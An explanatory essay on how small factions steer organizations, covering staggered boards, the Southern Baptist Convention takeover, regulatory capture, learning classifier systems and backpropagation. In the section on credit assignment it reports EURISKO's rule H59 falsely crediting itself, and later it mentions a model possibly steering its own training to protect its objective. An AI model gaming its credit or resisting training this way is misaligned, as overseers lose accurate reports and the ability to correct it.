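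| Year | Share of seats, five-year terms | Ten-year terms | Five-year terms, second year lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 40% | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 60% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 80% |
| 6 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| 7 | 100% | 70% | 100% |

If terms last $T$ years and an equal share of them ends each year, gaining a majority takes $\lfloor T/2 \rfloor + 1$ years, where the brackets mean rounding down. Doubling the terms from five years to ten therefore delays the majority from the third year to the sixth.

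Losing the appointing office in the second year delays the faction's majority by only one year, but the four members its opponents appoint that year stay until the seventh. If the faction loses the office in the fourth year instead, it keeps its majority but has to wait until the ninth year for the last seats. Staggered terms also protect a faction that holds every seat, because its opponents need three years of appointments to take the board back.

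### The Southern Baptist Convention

In 1979 a conservative faction began to use this method in the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States. Supporters call the result the conservative resurgence, and opponents call it the fundamentalist takeover. Each Southern Baptist church governs itself, but the convention owns six seminaries, two mission boards and a publishing house. The faction objected that seminary professors were teaching that parts of the Bible were not literally true. It wanted the institutions to uphold inerrancy, the belief that the Bible contains no errors, even about history and science.

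The churches send delegates, called messengers, to an annual meeting, where the messengers elect a president. The president names a Committee on Committees. That committee nominates the members of a second committee, known at the time as the Committee on Boards, which nominates trustees for the seminaries and agencies. The messengers vote on both sets of nominees, and the trustees choose who runs each institution.

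*25 years ago, conservative resurgence got its start* (2004), an account by the convention's own news service, Baptist Press, credits a conservative, Bill Powell, with working out what this chain made possible. Paul Pressler, a Houston judge, learned the strategy from Powell and promoted it with Paige Patterson, who ran a Bible college in Dallas. An earlier conservative president, the famous Dallas pastor W. A. Criswell, had won the office twice in the late 1960s but let a senior official give him a list of names for his appointments. When he heard about the strategy a decade later, he said things could have been different if he had known.

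In June 1979 the faction's candidate, Adrian Rogers, won on the first ballot against five rivals. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Proceedings* (1979) records 6,129 votes for him, or 51.36%. If 163 of his voters had chosen someone else, he would have faced a runoff. The outgoing president had already named that year's Committee on Committees, which included Cecil Sherman and Richard Jackson, both of whom later opposed the faction. Rogers named his own committee a year later, so the first trustees nominated through his appointees could not take their seats until 1981.

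The faction then had to keep winning. Bailey Smith won reelection with 60% in 1981, according to Baptist Press. Charles Stanley won with 55% in 1985, when a record 45,431 messengers came to Dallas, according to Christianity Today's *Church Politics Lead to a Showdown at the Southern Baptist Convention*. In the closest contest, in 1988, Jerry Vines received 15,804 votes, or 50.5%, against 15,112 for Jackson, according to Christianity Today's *Conservatives Rule Southern Baptists* (1988). Two years later Morris Chapman won with 58% of 38,000 votes, the faction's twelfth victory in a row, according to The Roanoke Times. The faction's opponents, who called themselves moderates, did not nominate a candidate against it in the following years.

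In 1985 the moderates also tried to break the chain of appointments at the Committee on Boards. A messenger from Virginia moved to replace all 52 nominees for the committee with the heads of state Baptist organizations. Stanley, who was presiding, ruled that messengers would have to propose substitutes one at a time, but the messengers overturned his ruling. After consulting parliamentarians and a lawyer, he ruled that the bylaws allowed them only to accept or reject the whole list, and they accepted it. This kind of take-it-or-leave-it vote favors the agenda setter.

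Conservatives gained control of the boards at different times. By the fall of 1987 they had a majority on the board of Southeastern Seminary in North Carolina. Christianity Today's *More Ferment Among Southern Baptists* reports that the board's new chairman announced, "We will hire faculty who believe that the Bible is without error." The seminary's president and faculty dean both decided to leave. Conservatives did not have a majority at Southern Seminary in Kentucky until 1990, according to Southern Baptist Theological Seminary's *Resurgence*. The last of the convention's institutions got a conservative head in 1994, 15 years after Rogers's election. The chain of appointments still operates, and in 2026 the president named a Committee on Committees with 68 members, two for each of 34 states and regions, according to Arkansas Baptist News' *SBC 2026 Committee on Committees announced*.

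### Did the faction capture anything?

Supporters say the faction returned the institutions to their owners. Its leaders believed, as Baptist News Global puts it, that the bureaucracies had become "too liberal and detached from rank-and-file Southern Baptists". They could cite a 1976 thesis, which found that 87% of first-year students at Southern Seminary had no doubt that Jesus was the son of God, compared with 63% of final-year students. In 1987 a Peace Committee with members from both sides found that the conflict came mainly from Baptists' differing views of the Bible. It recommended that the institutions hire people who reflected the dominant beliefs of Southern Baptists, and the messengers adopted the recommendation, according to The Pathway (2019).

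The sociologist Nancy Ammerman surveyed the denomination for her book *Baptist Battles*. According to *The Church Militant*, a review of the book in First Things, self-described fundamentalists made up about 11% of members but led the movement. Moderates made up about 17%, and most of the rest were what Ammerman called conservatives. The leaders therefore came from a smaller group than the one they defeated, but most members were closer in belief to the leaders than to the moderates. A 1991 review in Christianity Today treated her findings as a vindication of the faction.

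Opponents thought the conflict was about power. Sherman, who had argued against inerrancy on the Peace Committee, later wrote that the committee had been "buying time for the Fundamentalist takeover" (quoted in The Baptist Courier's *SBC Peace Committee’s legacy discussed 30 years later*). In 1985 Bill Sherman, a moderate from Nashville, asked Stanley to give the 45% who had voted against him some representation on the Committee on Committees. The system did not require such representation, so a faction with a narrow majority could fill nearly all the vacancies.

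Ammerman's figures show that most members shared the faction's general outlook, but they don't show that most members wanted its policy. A member could believe every word of the Bible and still be willing to employ professors who did not. Jackson, the moderates' candidate in 1988, believed in inerrancy, and nearly half the messengers voted for him. The messengers were also a small and self-selected group. Even the record crowd of 1985 was about 0.3% of the 14.3 million members. But the elections were open. The moderates copied the faction's method of getting sympathetic churches to send as many messengers as the rules allowed, and they still lost, by a wide margin in 1990.

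The faction steered the institutions by changing who ran them and what they taught. Whether this was capture depends on the institutions' purpose. The faction captured them if they existed to serve Baptists of differing views, but arguably corrected them if they existed to teach what most Southern Baptists believed. Either way, the faction's work was much easier because a majority already leaned toward it. A slight lean against Penrose's bloc similarly made the bloc's work much harder.

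### The farm program of the Tennessee Valley Authority

An organization may also give outsiders influence deliberately, to protect itself. Congress created the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) in 1933 to build dams, produce electricity and develop a poor region of the South. The sociologist Philip Selznick studied the agency during the Second World War and published *TVA and the Grass Roots* in 1949. The TVA said it worked democratically through local institutions. Selznick asked which institutions, and what they received in return.

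Harcourt Morgan, one of the TVA's three directors, had been president of the University of Tennessee. He took charge of agriculture, drew his staff largely from the region's state agricultural colleges, and ran the farm program through the colleges' advisory services. Those services had close ties to the American Farm Bureau Federation, a lobby in which better-off farmers had the most influence. Selznick found that the agricultural staff came to represent these allies inside the TVA. The staff helped keep a rival federal agency, the Soil Conservation Service, out of the valley. They also opposed the TVA's early policy of buying wide strips of land around its reservoirs for public use, which the TVA gave up. Tenant farmers and Black colleges got little from the program.

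Selznick called the process cooptation, in which an organization brings outsiders into its leadership or policymaking to head off a threat to its survival. The TVA gave up control of its farm program in exchange for influential defenders in Washington, who helped protect its more controversial business of selling public electricity. The agricultural staff were a small part of the agency, but they also influenced its land policy.

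In 1955 another sociologist, Alvin Gouldner, criticized both Selznick and Robert Michels, an earlier theorist of organizations, for pessimism. He argued that Selznick had dwelt on the pressures that defeat democratic aims and neglected those that support them. The facts also allow a milder reading. Morgan was a director from the beginning and believed in working through the colleges, so his staff were partly carrying out his policy. The other directors may have considered the farm program a reasonable concession to secure the electricity program.

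### When the leaders are the faction

Michels thought an organization's own leaders would end up steering it, even with no organized faction. In *Political Parties* (1911) he argued that any large organization must delegate work to full-time officials, who then acquire skills, information and contacts that ordinary members lack. These officials run the party's newspapers and control its funds. Most members do not attend meetings and are glad to have someone else do the work. Leaders also tend to admit only people who think as they do to their circle, so a challenger who reaches the top has often come to resemble them.

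Michels called this the "iron law of oligarchy". His main example was the German Social Democratic Party, which he chose because its principles and rules were democratic. If even that party had an entrenched leadership, he reasoned, other organizations would too. But one case cannot prove a general law, and at least one American printers' union stayed democratic for decades. The sociologist Darcy Leach pointed out in 2005 that Michels never clearly defined oligarchy or specified what evidence would count against his claim.

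The leaders Michels described also need not have a new goal for the organization. He expected socialist officials to grow cautious because a failed revolution could destroy the party that employed them. Like Crozier's maintenance workers, such leaders mainly protect their own position, but this may stop the organization from changing direction.

### Joining in order to steer

Outsiders can try to join an organization to pursue their own goal from inside it, a strategy called entryism. In 1934 Leon Trotsky urged his few French followers to dissolve their group and join the much larger Socialist party. They did so that August and grew to about 300 activists, but the Socialist leaders soon began to expel them. In Britain, a Trotskyist group called Militant had a few thousand supporters in the early 1980s, yet it controlled the Labour Party's youth wing and Liverpool's city council before Labour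 expelled its leading members.

Entryists do best where few people compete for the posts. If a party branch has 500 members but only 20 come to meetings, 21 newcomers who always attend can choose its officers. Those officers may then help select candidates or send delegates to the party's conference, which gives the group a say in the wider party.

The Southern Baptist conservatives already belonged to the denomination and campaigned openly, so they were not entryists. Criswell, for example, wrote to the pastors of all 36,000 churches before the 1985 vote. Entryists often have to hide their organization, which makes recruiting harder and gives their hosts a reason to expel them when the hosts find out.

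### Steering from outside

A group may not need to join an organization to steer it. In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, which is now known as regulatory capture. Governments can do things for a company that the company cannot do for itself, such as keeping out competitors or fixing prices.

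The argument depends on who has enough at stake to follow an issue. Suppose a rule takes one dollar a year from each of ten million customers and gives two million dollars to each of five companies. Each company gains enough to pay for lawyers, lobbyists and campaign contributions. A customer would lose more than a dollar's worth of time by spending an afternoon studying the rule. The customers are a routine majority in the sense used here, except that they do have an interest in the matter, though it is too small for each to pursue individually.

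Stigler noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had let no new major carrier start up since the board was created in 1938. He also described truck weight limits in Texas and Louisiana in the 1930s, which allowed 7,000 pounds for a truck that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 for a truck that served only one. This difference is hard to explain as a way to protect roads or drivers.

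In Stigler's theory, companies steer an agency they do not belong to by offering politicians votes and money. They may also seek the appointment of friendly regulators. The theory is weaker at explaining why capture ends. In 1978, for example, Congress opened the airline business to competition, although most large airlines opposed the change.

### What control over appointments requires

Controlling appointments helps a faction only while the posts exist and keep their powers. After the 1978 law, the Civil Aeronautics Board gradually lost its powers, and it closed at the end of 1984. Whatever influence the airlines had over it was then no longer of use. A faction that has spent five years filling a board can likewise lose its control if someone above the board abolishes it or moves its powers elsewhere. The moderates of 1985 proposed a less drastic change, which was to reduce the president's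 power of appointment. Stanley sent most of their motions to the convention's executive committee, where conservatives already had nearly half the seats.

The people in those posts must also have the power to fill other posts, and must use it. Criswell held the same office as Rogers but let someone else pick the appointees. An institution can also remove itself from the chain of appointments. After conservatives won control of the Missouri Baptist Convention, a separate state body, five of its agencies changed their charters in 2000 and 2001 so that their own trustees would choose new ones. The state convention went to court to regain control of them. Parts of a neural network don't appoint one another, because training sets all the weights. However, programmers have built systems whose components pass rewards to one another.

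Finally, the faction must be able to recognize its supporters. If only 80% of its appointees to the 20-seat board are loyal, it gets its majority in the fourth year instead of the third. If half or fewer are loyal, it never gets one. These errors need not build up along a chain of committees, because the loyal members of a committee that is 80% loyal can outvote the rest and nominate only people the faction trusts. Belief in inerrancy was a convenient first test for the Southern Baptist conservatives, but Jackson would have passed it, so they also had to know who would vote to make that belief a condition of employment.

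## Who gets the credit: programs built like organizations, and backpropagation

A company that wants to promote its best people has to work out who contributed to its success. If profits rise, the cause may be the sales staff, the engineers, or a competitor's bad year. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) defines credit assignment as the problem of using feedback about a strategy's success to improve the strategy, when it consists of interacting pieces. The pieces may be people, rules, or the weights of a neural network.

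Credit matters for steering because the parts that receive it usually gain influence. A part that can collect credit for work it didn't do may gain influence without benefiting the whole. Some early learning programs had this problem. Their parts were as simple as a neural network's, but they earned, paid and saved like businesses.

### Rules that pay one another

The computer scientist John Holland introduced classifier systems in 1976. They are collections of rules of the form "if this condition holds, post this message". A message can be an action, or it can trigger another rule by satisfying its condition, so a long sequence of rules may fire between one reward and the next. *Credit Assignment in Rule Discovery Systems Based on Genetic Algorithms* (Grefenstette, 1988) addresses this difficulty.

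Holland's solution, from 1980, was the bucket brigade, which takes its name from the lines of people who pass buckets of water toward a fire. Bull (2014), in *A Brief History of Learning Classifier Systems*, explains how it works. Each rule has a strength, which serves as its bank balance. When a rule's condition holds, it bids for the right to post its message:

$$\text{bid} = \beta \times \text{specificity} \times \text{strength}.$$

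Here $\beta$ is a small constant, and specificity is the fraction of the condition that requires a particular value instead of accepting anything. Higher bids are more likely to win. The rules that won on the previous step split the winners' bids equally, and the rule that produced the last output receives any outside reward. The program occasionally breeds new rules from strong ones and deletes weak ones. *Emergent Behaviors of Classifier Systems* (Forrest and Miller, 1989) compares each rule to a middleman in a chain of production.

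Suppose rule A opens a door, rule B walks through it, and rule C picks up food worth 50. Each rule starts with a strength of 100 and bids a tenth of what it has. No rule comes before A to receive its bids, so they leave the system.

| | Strength of A | Strength of B | Strength of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| After 1 run | 100 | 100 | 140 |
| After 2 runs | 100 | 104 | 176 |
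| After 3 runs | 100.4 | 111.2 | 208.4 |
| Eventually | 500 | 500 | 500 |

On the first run, C pays B 10 and collects 50, so only C gains. On the second, C has more to bid and pays B 14. On the third, B passes some of this gain to A by paying it 10.4. The strengths level off at 500, where each rule pays 50 and receives 50 on every run. A ends up as strong as C, although A never collects the food reward directly.

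### Collecting without contributing

Published versions of the scheme differ on whether all the rules active at the end share the outside reward. Suppose these rules share it, and add a rule P that fires whenever C does but posts a message with no effect. P and C now each receive 25, and both settle at a strength of 250. A program that breeds new rules from its strongest ones will copy P as readily as C.

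P can do well even if it does harm. If its message spoils some of the food and the reward falls to 40, P still collects 20 per run and settles at a strength of 200, while C falls to 200 and A and B fall to 400. Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, call this a tragedy of the commons. Because no rule clearly owns the reward, any rule can gain by being active when the reward arrives.

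Demski describes parasitic rules that gain strength by activating useful rules. If a rule Q copies B's message one step later and C responds to the copy, C passes strength to Q, and Q passes strength to B. Q ends up with a strength of 500, although the chain worked just as well without it.

Stronger rules can also bid more to post their messages. The list of messages has a fixed length, so P, with a strength of 200, would often keep a useful new rule with a strength of 100 from posting. Parasites were one of several difficulties with these systems. Forrest and Miller reported that it was hard to build classifier systems that could follow long chains of reasoning, and according to Bull, interest in them faded. It revived after 1995, when Stewart Wilson's XCS system began to rate rules by how accurately they predicted their reward. A rule that predicts 25 and gets 25 then rates as highly as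 one that predicts 500 and gets 500, so a larger reward no longer helps a rule to multiply.

### A rule that signed its name to discoveries

Douglas Lenat's program EURISKO looked for new concepts, and for new rules to guide its own search, in fields from set theory to chip design. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program kept a record for each concept and rule. One entry, Worth, ran from 0 to 1,000 and reflected how useful the item had been. Another recorded who or what had created it. Other things being equal, EURISKO ran rules with a higher Worth first.

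Credit was hard to assign even between Lenat and his program, EURISKO. The fleets it designed won a national spaceship wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. During the design runs, Lenat checked the results about every 12 hours, removing rules he thought were bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and the program about 40%.

One of the first rules that EURISKO created, H59, soon reached a Worth of 999. Lenat examined it with some excitement but could not at first see what it did so well. He eventually found that whenever a new conjecture with a high Worth appeared, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers. This kind of trick was hard to prevent because EURISKO's rules could change any of its code, including any safeguard Lenat might add. In the end he put a small part of the code where the rules could not modify it.

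P only has to be active when the reward arrives, but H59 needed permission to alter the records that the ratings depended on. H59's high rating did little to steer EURISKO, because H59 only added its name to those records when it ran. A rule that also directed the search toward prime numbers, for example, would have been a more serious problem, because its false rating would have made EURISKO favor that search.

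### Giving every result an owner

Eric Baum designed a system called Hayek to remove parasites by changing the rules of the economy. In *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents* (1999), he describes the aim as giving each part an incentive to improve the performance of the whole system. The parts, which he calls agents, are small computer programs that each hold some money.

Hayek runs a series of auctions in which the programs bid for the right to act. Each program simulates its next actions, estimates the value of the resulting situation, and bids that estimate, or all its money if it has less. The highest bidder pays its bid to the previous winner and carries out its actions. It then collects any reward from outside, along with the winning bid in the next auction. Successful programs create altered copies of themselves, and Hayek deletes programs that lose their starting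 capital.

Baum and Durdanovic base the design on three conditions. Everything must belong to some program, the programs must trade voluntarily, and whatever one program pays, another must receive. If the programs also make only profitable trades, a new one can earn money only by increasing the total the system receives from outside. Baum and Durdanovic cite Miller and Drexler (1988), whose *Comparative Ecology* compares biological ecosystems, markets and EURISKO as models for evolving capable software.

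In the food example, suppose C would bid 49 for the right to pick up the food. To act before C, the parasite P has to bid more than 49. It can then sell to C for only 49, because it has done nothing to make the food worth more. P therefore loses money every time it acts, and it loses more if it spoils some of the food. Baum's *Toward a Model of Mind as a Laissez-Faire Economy of Idiots* states the principle that newcomers can enter the market only if they have greater expected utility than their direct competitors.

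Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle in which it had to copy a stack of colored blocks, using three other stacks as working space. Hayek was rewarded only when the copy was complete. Starting from random code, it evolved a population of 1,000 or more programs that divided the work. A few removed wrongly placed blocks, most added correct ones, and others signaled that the copy was finished. In its best run, Hayek solved almost 90% of puzzles with 200 blocks to copy. The other learning methods they tried solved puzzles with at most eight blocks.

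For the 200-block result, the researchers had given Hayek a ready-made instruction that counted the correct blocks. Without it, Hayek developed a rough substitute and solved puzzles of about 50 blocks. It also learned to solve about half of a scrambled Rubik's cube, but stopped improving after a few days.

The researchers also tried breaking their own rules. When the programs could create money, the system learned to do that instead of solving hard problems. When money drained away too quickly, the economy collapsed into nearly random behavior. In another set of runs, they chose the winner of each auction at random, weighted by the bids, as in one of Wilson's earlier classifier systems. These runs never got past six blocks. This shows that the form of the auction matters, but parasites may not have caused the failure, because random draws also make the system less predictable.

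Hayek's rules still let a program save money and spend it badly. Suppose a program has earned 500 more than it needs to survive, then starts to overvalue a useless action and loses 10 each time it wins an auction. It can win 50 auctions before the extra money runs out. Carlier and Davidson's employee, who buys a gun with honestly earned wages, has the same kind of freedom.

### Promoting people and choosing between firms

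The problem of parasites helped divide researchers on classifier systems. Holland's approach, called the Michigan style, gives credit to individual rules. The Pittsburgh style keeps or discards whole sets of rules according to how well each set performs. Demski compares the Michigan style to a company that promotes and pays bonuses to employees who do well and fires those who don't. The Pittsburgh style is more like customers choosing between companies, with the worse ones going out of business.

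When a program selects whole sets of rules, undeserved credit doesn't help a rule survive. If a set scores 40 with the harmful rule P and 50 without it, the program keeps the set without P, whatever P's share of the 40 would have been. If P were harmless, it could still survive, because the set would score just as well with it as without it. The drawback is that a set's score doesn't show which rule to remove, so the program has to try many sets.

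In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, the essayist Gwern argues that real companies combine the two methods. A company is run internally on quick but unreliable signals, such as the number of daily users, the esteem of colleagues, and stock options. It is also subject to a slower external test that is much harder to game, which is that it goes bankrupt if it loses money for long enough. Gwern notes that bankruptcy alone would give a company only a single bit of information about billions of decisions. Its managers could not tell whether the cause was the wrong accountant, too little research, or a change in the law.

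In 2018, DeepMind built a version of this arrangement for programs that played capture the flag in teams. Each of 30 players learned from its own internal rewards for events such as capturing a flag. The system then replaced players that lost too often with altered copies of better ones, changing their internal rewards as well. It would eventually replace a player that learned to collect points while its team lost.

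The outside test is weaker for companies. Gwern notes that a firm cannot copy itself accurately, so a well-run firm does not produce equally well-run descendants. The test is also slow. Sears took decades to decline, and a unit may keep steering its company in a costly direction for years if the rest of the business makes enough money.

### What backpropagation passes back

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the loss. Backpropagation calculates these effects. Each weight therefore gets its own feedback, based on the performance of the whole network.

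Suppose the network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w_1$ to get $h$, then multiplies $h$ by a second weight $w_2$ to get its output $y$. The loss is $J = \tfrac{1}{2}(y-t)^2$, where $t$ is the right answer. If $x = 1$, $w_1 = 2$, $w_2 = 3$ and $t = 5$, then $h$ is 2, $y$ is 6, and the loss is 0.5.

Backpropagation starts from the output, which is too high by 1, and works backward:

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_2} = (y-t)\,h = 1 \times 2 = 2,$$

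$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial h} = (y-t)\,w_2 = 1 \times 3 = 3,$$

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial w_1} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial h}\,x = 3 \times 1 = 3.$$

The last figure means that a small increase in $w_1$ raises the loss by about three times that increase. If $w_1$ goes from 2 to 2.01, the loss rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. Gradient descent moves each weight in the direction that lowers the loss, in proportion to its figure. With a step size of 0.05, $w_1$ falls to 1.85 and $w_2$ to 2.9. The output becomes 5.365, and the loss drops to about 0.07.

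In backpropagation, as in the bucket brigade, information travels from the end of the chain to the beginning, one link at a time. Forrest and Miller thought the two methods played similar roles, and Demski calls backpropagation essentially the correct version of what the bucket brigade was meant to do. But the 2 and the 3 are rates of change, not payments to the weights. One weight's figure can grow without the other's shrinking, because the figures are not shares of a fixed reward. They are no longer needed once the weights have been updated, though some versions of gradient descent keep a running average of them. That average is part of the training program, and the network cannot use it.

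In a neural network, the closest equivalent to a Hayek program's money balance is the size of the weights through which later layers receive a part's signal. Training tends to increase these weights when a stronger signal would lower the loss, and to reduce them when it would raise the loss. Unlike a Hayek program with its money, the part cannot save this influence for later or transfer it to another purpose.

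### False credit and real credit

A parasite like P would get no credit from backpropagation. Suppose the network has an extra neuron whose weighted sum is well below zero on this example, so that it outputs zero. Small changes to the weights leading into or out of it would not affect $y$, so their gradients are zero, however well the network does. If an active neuron makes the answer worse, its gradients are generally not zero, and training uses them to adjust its weights in the direction that reduces the harm. H59's trick of adding its name to the list of discoverers would not work either, because backpropagation has no such list and calculates each weight's effect from the network's own arithmetic.

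This accuracy holds only with respect to the loss. When a network learns by trial and error, it may be unclear which of its actions led to a reward. One simple method, which Gwern illustrates with the video game Pong, makes every move from a won game more likely and every move from a lost game less likely. A pointless move in a winning game therefore gets credit, much as P does. Over thousands of games these errors should mostly cancel out, because the same pointless move also occurs in losing games. Demski notes that this depends on the network meeting similar situations repeatedly.

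Even when credit is assigned correctly, backpropagation will strengthen a part that lowers the training loss but would behave badly elsewhere. In the earlier maze, every door in training was red. Suppose a network scores each object by adding a weight $a$ if it is a door and a weight $b$ if it is red, and the right score for a red door is 1. If $a$ starts at 0 and $b$ at 0.8, the score is 0.2 too low. The two weights affect the loss equally, so training raises each by 0.1, to 0.1 and 0.9. In a maze with blue doors and red chairs, the network then gives a door 0.1 and a chair 0.9.

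Similarly, if an embedded optimizer's signal helps on the training examples, training will keep the signal and adjust the rest of the network to use it, whatever the optimizer's objective would favor in other situations. Researchers disagree about whether a sufficiently capable model could influence its own training, for instance by choosing its behavior to protect its current objective.

In the maze, more practice on red doors would not help. Once $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the loss on a red door is zero, and so are both gradients. The weights will change again only if the training examples include something like a blue door or a red chair.

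## How often small units succeed, and how much they change

People remember the Kwantung Army's plot because it worked. Most staffs and factions that try to steer an organization and fail leave little trace, so famous cases are almost useless for estimating how often small units succeed. Suppose 1,000 units try and 50 succeed. If historians write about 40 of the successes and only 10 of the failures, someone who reads every account will see an 80% success rate, when the true rate is 5%.

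The same selection also distorts conclusions about why units succeed. Every successful staff in a collection may have had figures that nobody above it could check, but that advantage explains little if most of the forgotten staffs had it too. Finding out how much an advantage matters requires comparing the successful units with ones that failed, or with ordinary ones that nobody had a reason to write about.

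Economists have avoided part of this problem by using records that include ordinary cases as well as dramatic ones. They measure how much an organization's results change when a different person takes over a post, or when the same person stops agreeing with the leadership. A researcher could do something similar with a neural network by changing one part's objective, leaving the rest alone, and measuring how much the output changes.

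### Officials who disagree with the president

A new US president replaces the political appointees, who hold about 0.24% of federal positions, but the career civil servants stay. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023) used this pattern to study procurement officers, who help choose the government's suppliers and monitor their work. They matched personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations and examined about a million contracts for services and public works. Because the White House changed party during this period, they could compare the same officer under a president of the officer's own party and under one from the other party.

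The average contract ran 18.6% over its planned cost. Political disagreement with the president raised the overrun by about 1% of the contract's initial value, or about 6% of the average overrun. Nearly all the effect came from contracts worth at least $25,000. For a typical $100,000 contract, the figures imply an overrun of about $28,000, and disagreement adds about $1,800 to it.

The overruns look more like low morale than sabotage. They rose by similar amounts for Democrats under a Republican president and for Republicans under a Democrat. Officers' workloads and the difficulty of their contracts did not change noticeably with the president's party. In a government survey, likely Democrats reported more effort and a stronger commitment to their department's mission under Democratic presidents. This evidence is indirect because the survey did not ask about party, so the researchers estimated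 it from each person's department, sex and minority status.

An officer who dislikes the president's energy policy might carelessly supervise the contract for a new power line, but doesn't decide whether to build the line. Routine therefore seems to have kept these officers' politics from having much effect on what they bought. But the study averages over more than 15,000 people who acted separately, in posts far from the top. An organized group, or one official in a more powerful post, might have a much larger effect.

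### Officials who are good or bad at their jobs

Who holds a post can matter more than whether that person agrees with the leadership. *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness* (Best, Hjort and Szakonyi, 2023) examines 16 million purchases of standard goods by Russian public bodies between 2011 and 2016. Purchasing officers were supposed to pay as little as possible within the rules. Many officers bought for several organizations, and many organizations used several officers, so the researchers could estimate the effects of officers and organizations separately. When an organization switched from one of the worst-performing quarter of officers to one of the best-performing quarter, the prices it paid fell by an average of 18%. Prices did not start falling until the new officer took over.

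Best and colleagues attribute 39% of the variation in prices for the same goods to officers and organizations, in roughly equal shares. That figure is a ratio of standard deviations. Statisticians more often compare variances, which are the squares of standard deviations. By that measure, officers and organizations together account for about 15% of the variation (0.39 squared), and officers alone for about 4%. The 18% drop in price is still large, but most of the variation has other causes.

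The better officers mainly attracted more bidders. In one purchase of winter boots for an orphanage in Saratov, the officer disqualified a firm because its application omitted the height of the sole and heel. Only two bids came in, and the orphanage paid nearly the maximum price. Regional measures of corruption barely predicted which officers would overpay, so the differences between officers seem to come more from competence than from private aims. Overpaying for boots through incompetence does not steer the orphanage toward any goal.

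Rules also affected how much the individual officer mattered. For part of each year, Russia favored domestic goods by paying winning bidders who offered foreign goods only 85% of their bid. The policy lowered prices by 12% under the least effective quarter of officers, but by only 0.7% under the most effective quarter. The same officers in the same posts therefore got more similar prices when the policy applied.

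### Managers who change companies

Top managers have more freedom than procurement officers, so their personal preferences might show more clearly. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) followed about 500 executives who had each worked at least three years at two or more large American companies. They predicted each company's policies from its past behavior, its finances and the year, then checked how much more of the variation they could explain by adding the identity of its managers.

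| Company policy or result | Variation explained without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Dividends as a share of earnings | 65% | 72% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

Managers also seemed to take their habits with them. If an executive's first company made one more acquisition a year than expected, the executive's second company tended to make about half an acquisition a year more than expected. The second company's policies mostly changed after the executive arrived, not in the three years before.

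Bertrand and Schoar did not claim to have measured the managers' causal effect, since companies do not hire executives at random. A board that wants the company to expand may look for someone who likes buying companies. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Fee, Hadlock and Pierce tried to remove the board's choice of timing by studying chief executives who left for reasons unrelated to company policy. *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), their summary of an earlier version that covered 8,615 companies, lists these reasons as deaths, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirements. Investment, debt, growth and profitability did not change unusually after these departures.

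Policies did change unusually sharply after other departures, especially when the board probably had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues take this as a sign that managers' styles do affect policy, but in ways the board anticipates. If so, the board sets the company's direction through its choice of manager.

A second criticism concerns the statistics. Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, repeated the 2003 analysis and generally found weaker effects. They then assigned managers at random to companies where they had never worked, and these false assignments appeared to matter about as much as the real ones. One likely reason is that companies go through unusual periods. If a company makes many acquisitions over four years, the method can attribute them to any manager assigned to those years.

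Managers may still have influence despite these criticisms. Jarosiewicz and Ross suggest that managers' style may be too complex to show up in financial statements. But the explained variation in the table does not reliably measure how far one person can steer a company.

### Where a unit failed to steer

Averages do not show why a particular unit fails. Michels's law predicts that a large organization's leaders will entrench themselves, but the International Typographical Union, a North American printers' union, had two parties competing for its offices, and members repeatedly voted their leaders out, including sitting presidents in 1938 and 1944. In *Union Democracy* (1956), Seymour Martin Lipset, Martin Trow and James Coleman drew on interviews with New York printers to examine how this was possible.

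Printers often worked at night and spent their free time together. They ran their own clubs and sports teams, where they discussed union politics and learned to manage an organization. The large local branches were fairly independent, so opponents of the national leaders had somewhere to build support. Officers did not earn far more than skilled printers and could return to the trade if they lost an election.

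The printers had information, political skills and organizations of their own, and a second party was ready to take over, so their leaders did not face the passive majority that Michels described. Lipset and his colleagues chose the union because it was unusual, so their study does not show how common such exceptions to Michels's law are.

Militant, the Trotskyist group inside the British Labour Party, had more success at first. Its supporters were a minority of Labour's councillors in Liverpool, but they dominated the council's leadership after Labour won control in 1983. In 1984 the council threatened to spend more than it could legally raise, and the national Conservative government made concessions. The council also built several thousand homes before the group failed.

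The council tried again in 1985, and this time it began to run out of money. To gain time, it sent dismissal notices, some by taxi, to about 31,000 of its workers. Neil Kinnock, Labour's national leader, denounced the council at the party's conference that October. The party's national executive suspended the Liverpool branch and in 1986 expelled several leading supporters of Militant, including Derek Hatton, the council's deputy leader.

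Militant had taken over local posts but did not control the national executive, which could remove the people who held them. It also tried to commit Labour to a fight that Kinnock could benefit from abandoning. In the earlier example of the general and the province, the government lost 3 in political support by withdrawing. Kinnock probably gained support instead, since many voters approved of his attack on Militant.

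OpenAI's directors had the formal authority that Militant lacked. On November 17, 2023, four of the six board members of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. They said he had not been "consistently candid" with them but gave few details. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. One of the four, Ilya Sutskever, signed it too. OpenAI announced a deal for Altman's return less than a week after the dismissal, and only one of the four kept a seat on the board.

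The threat was believable because Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered to hire the staff. Many employees were also waiting to sell some of their stake in the company in a deal that the crisis had put at risk. Each employee could also see from the letter that they would not be leaving alone.

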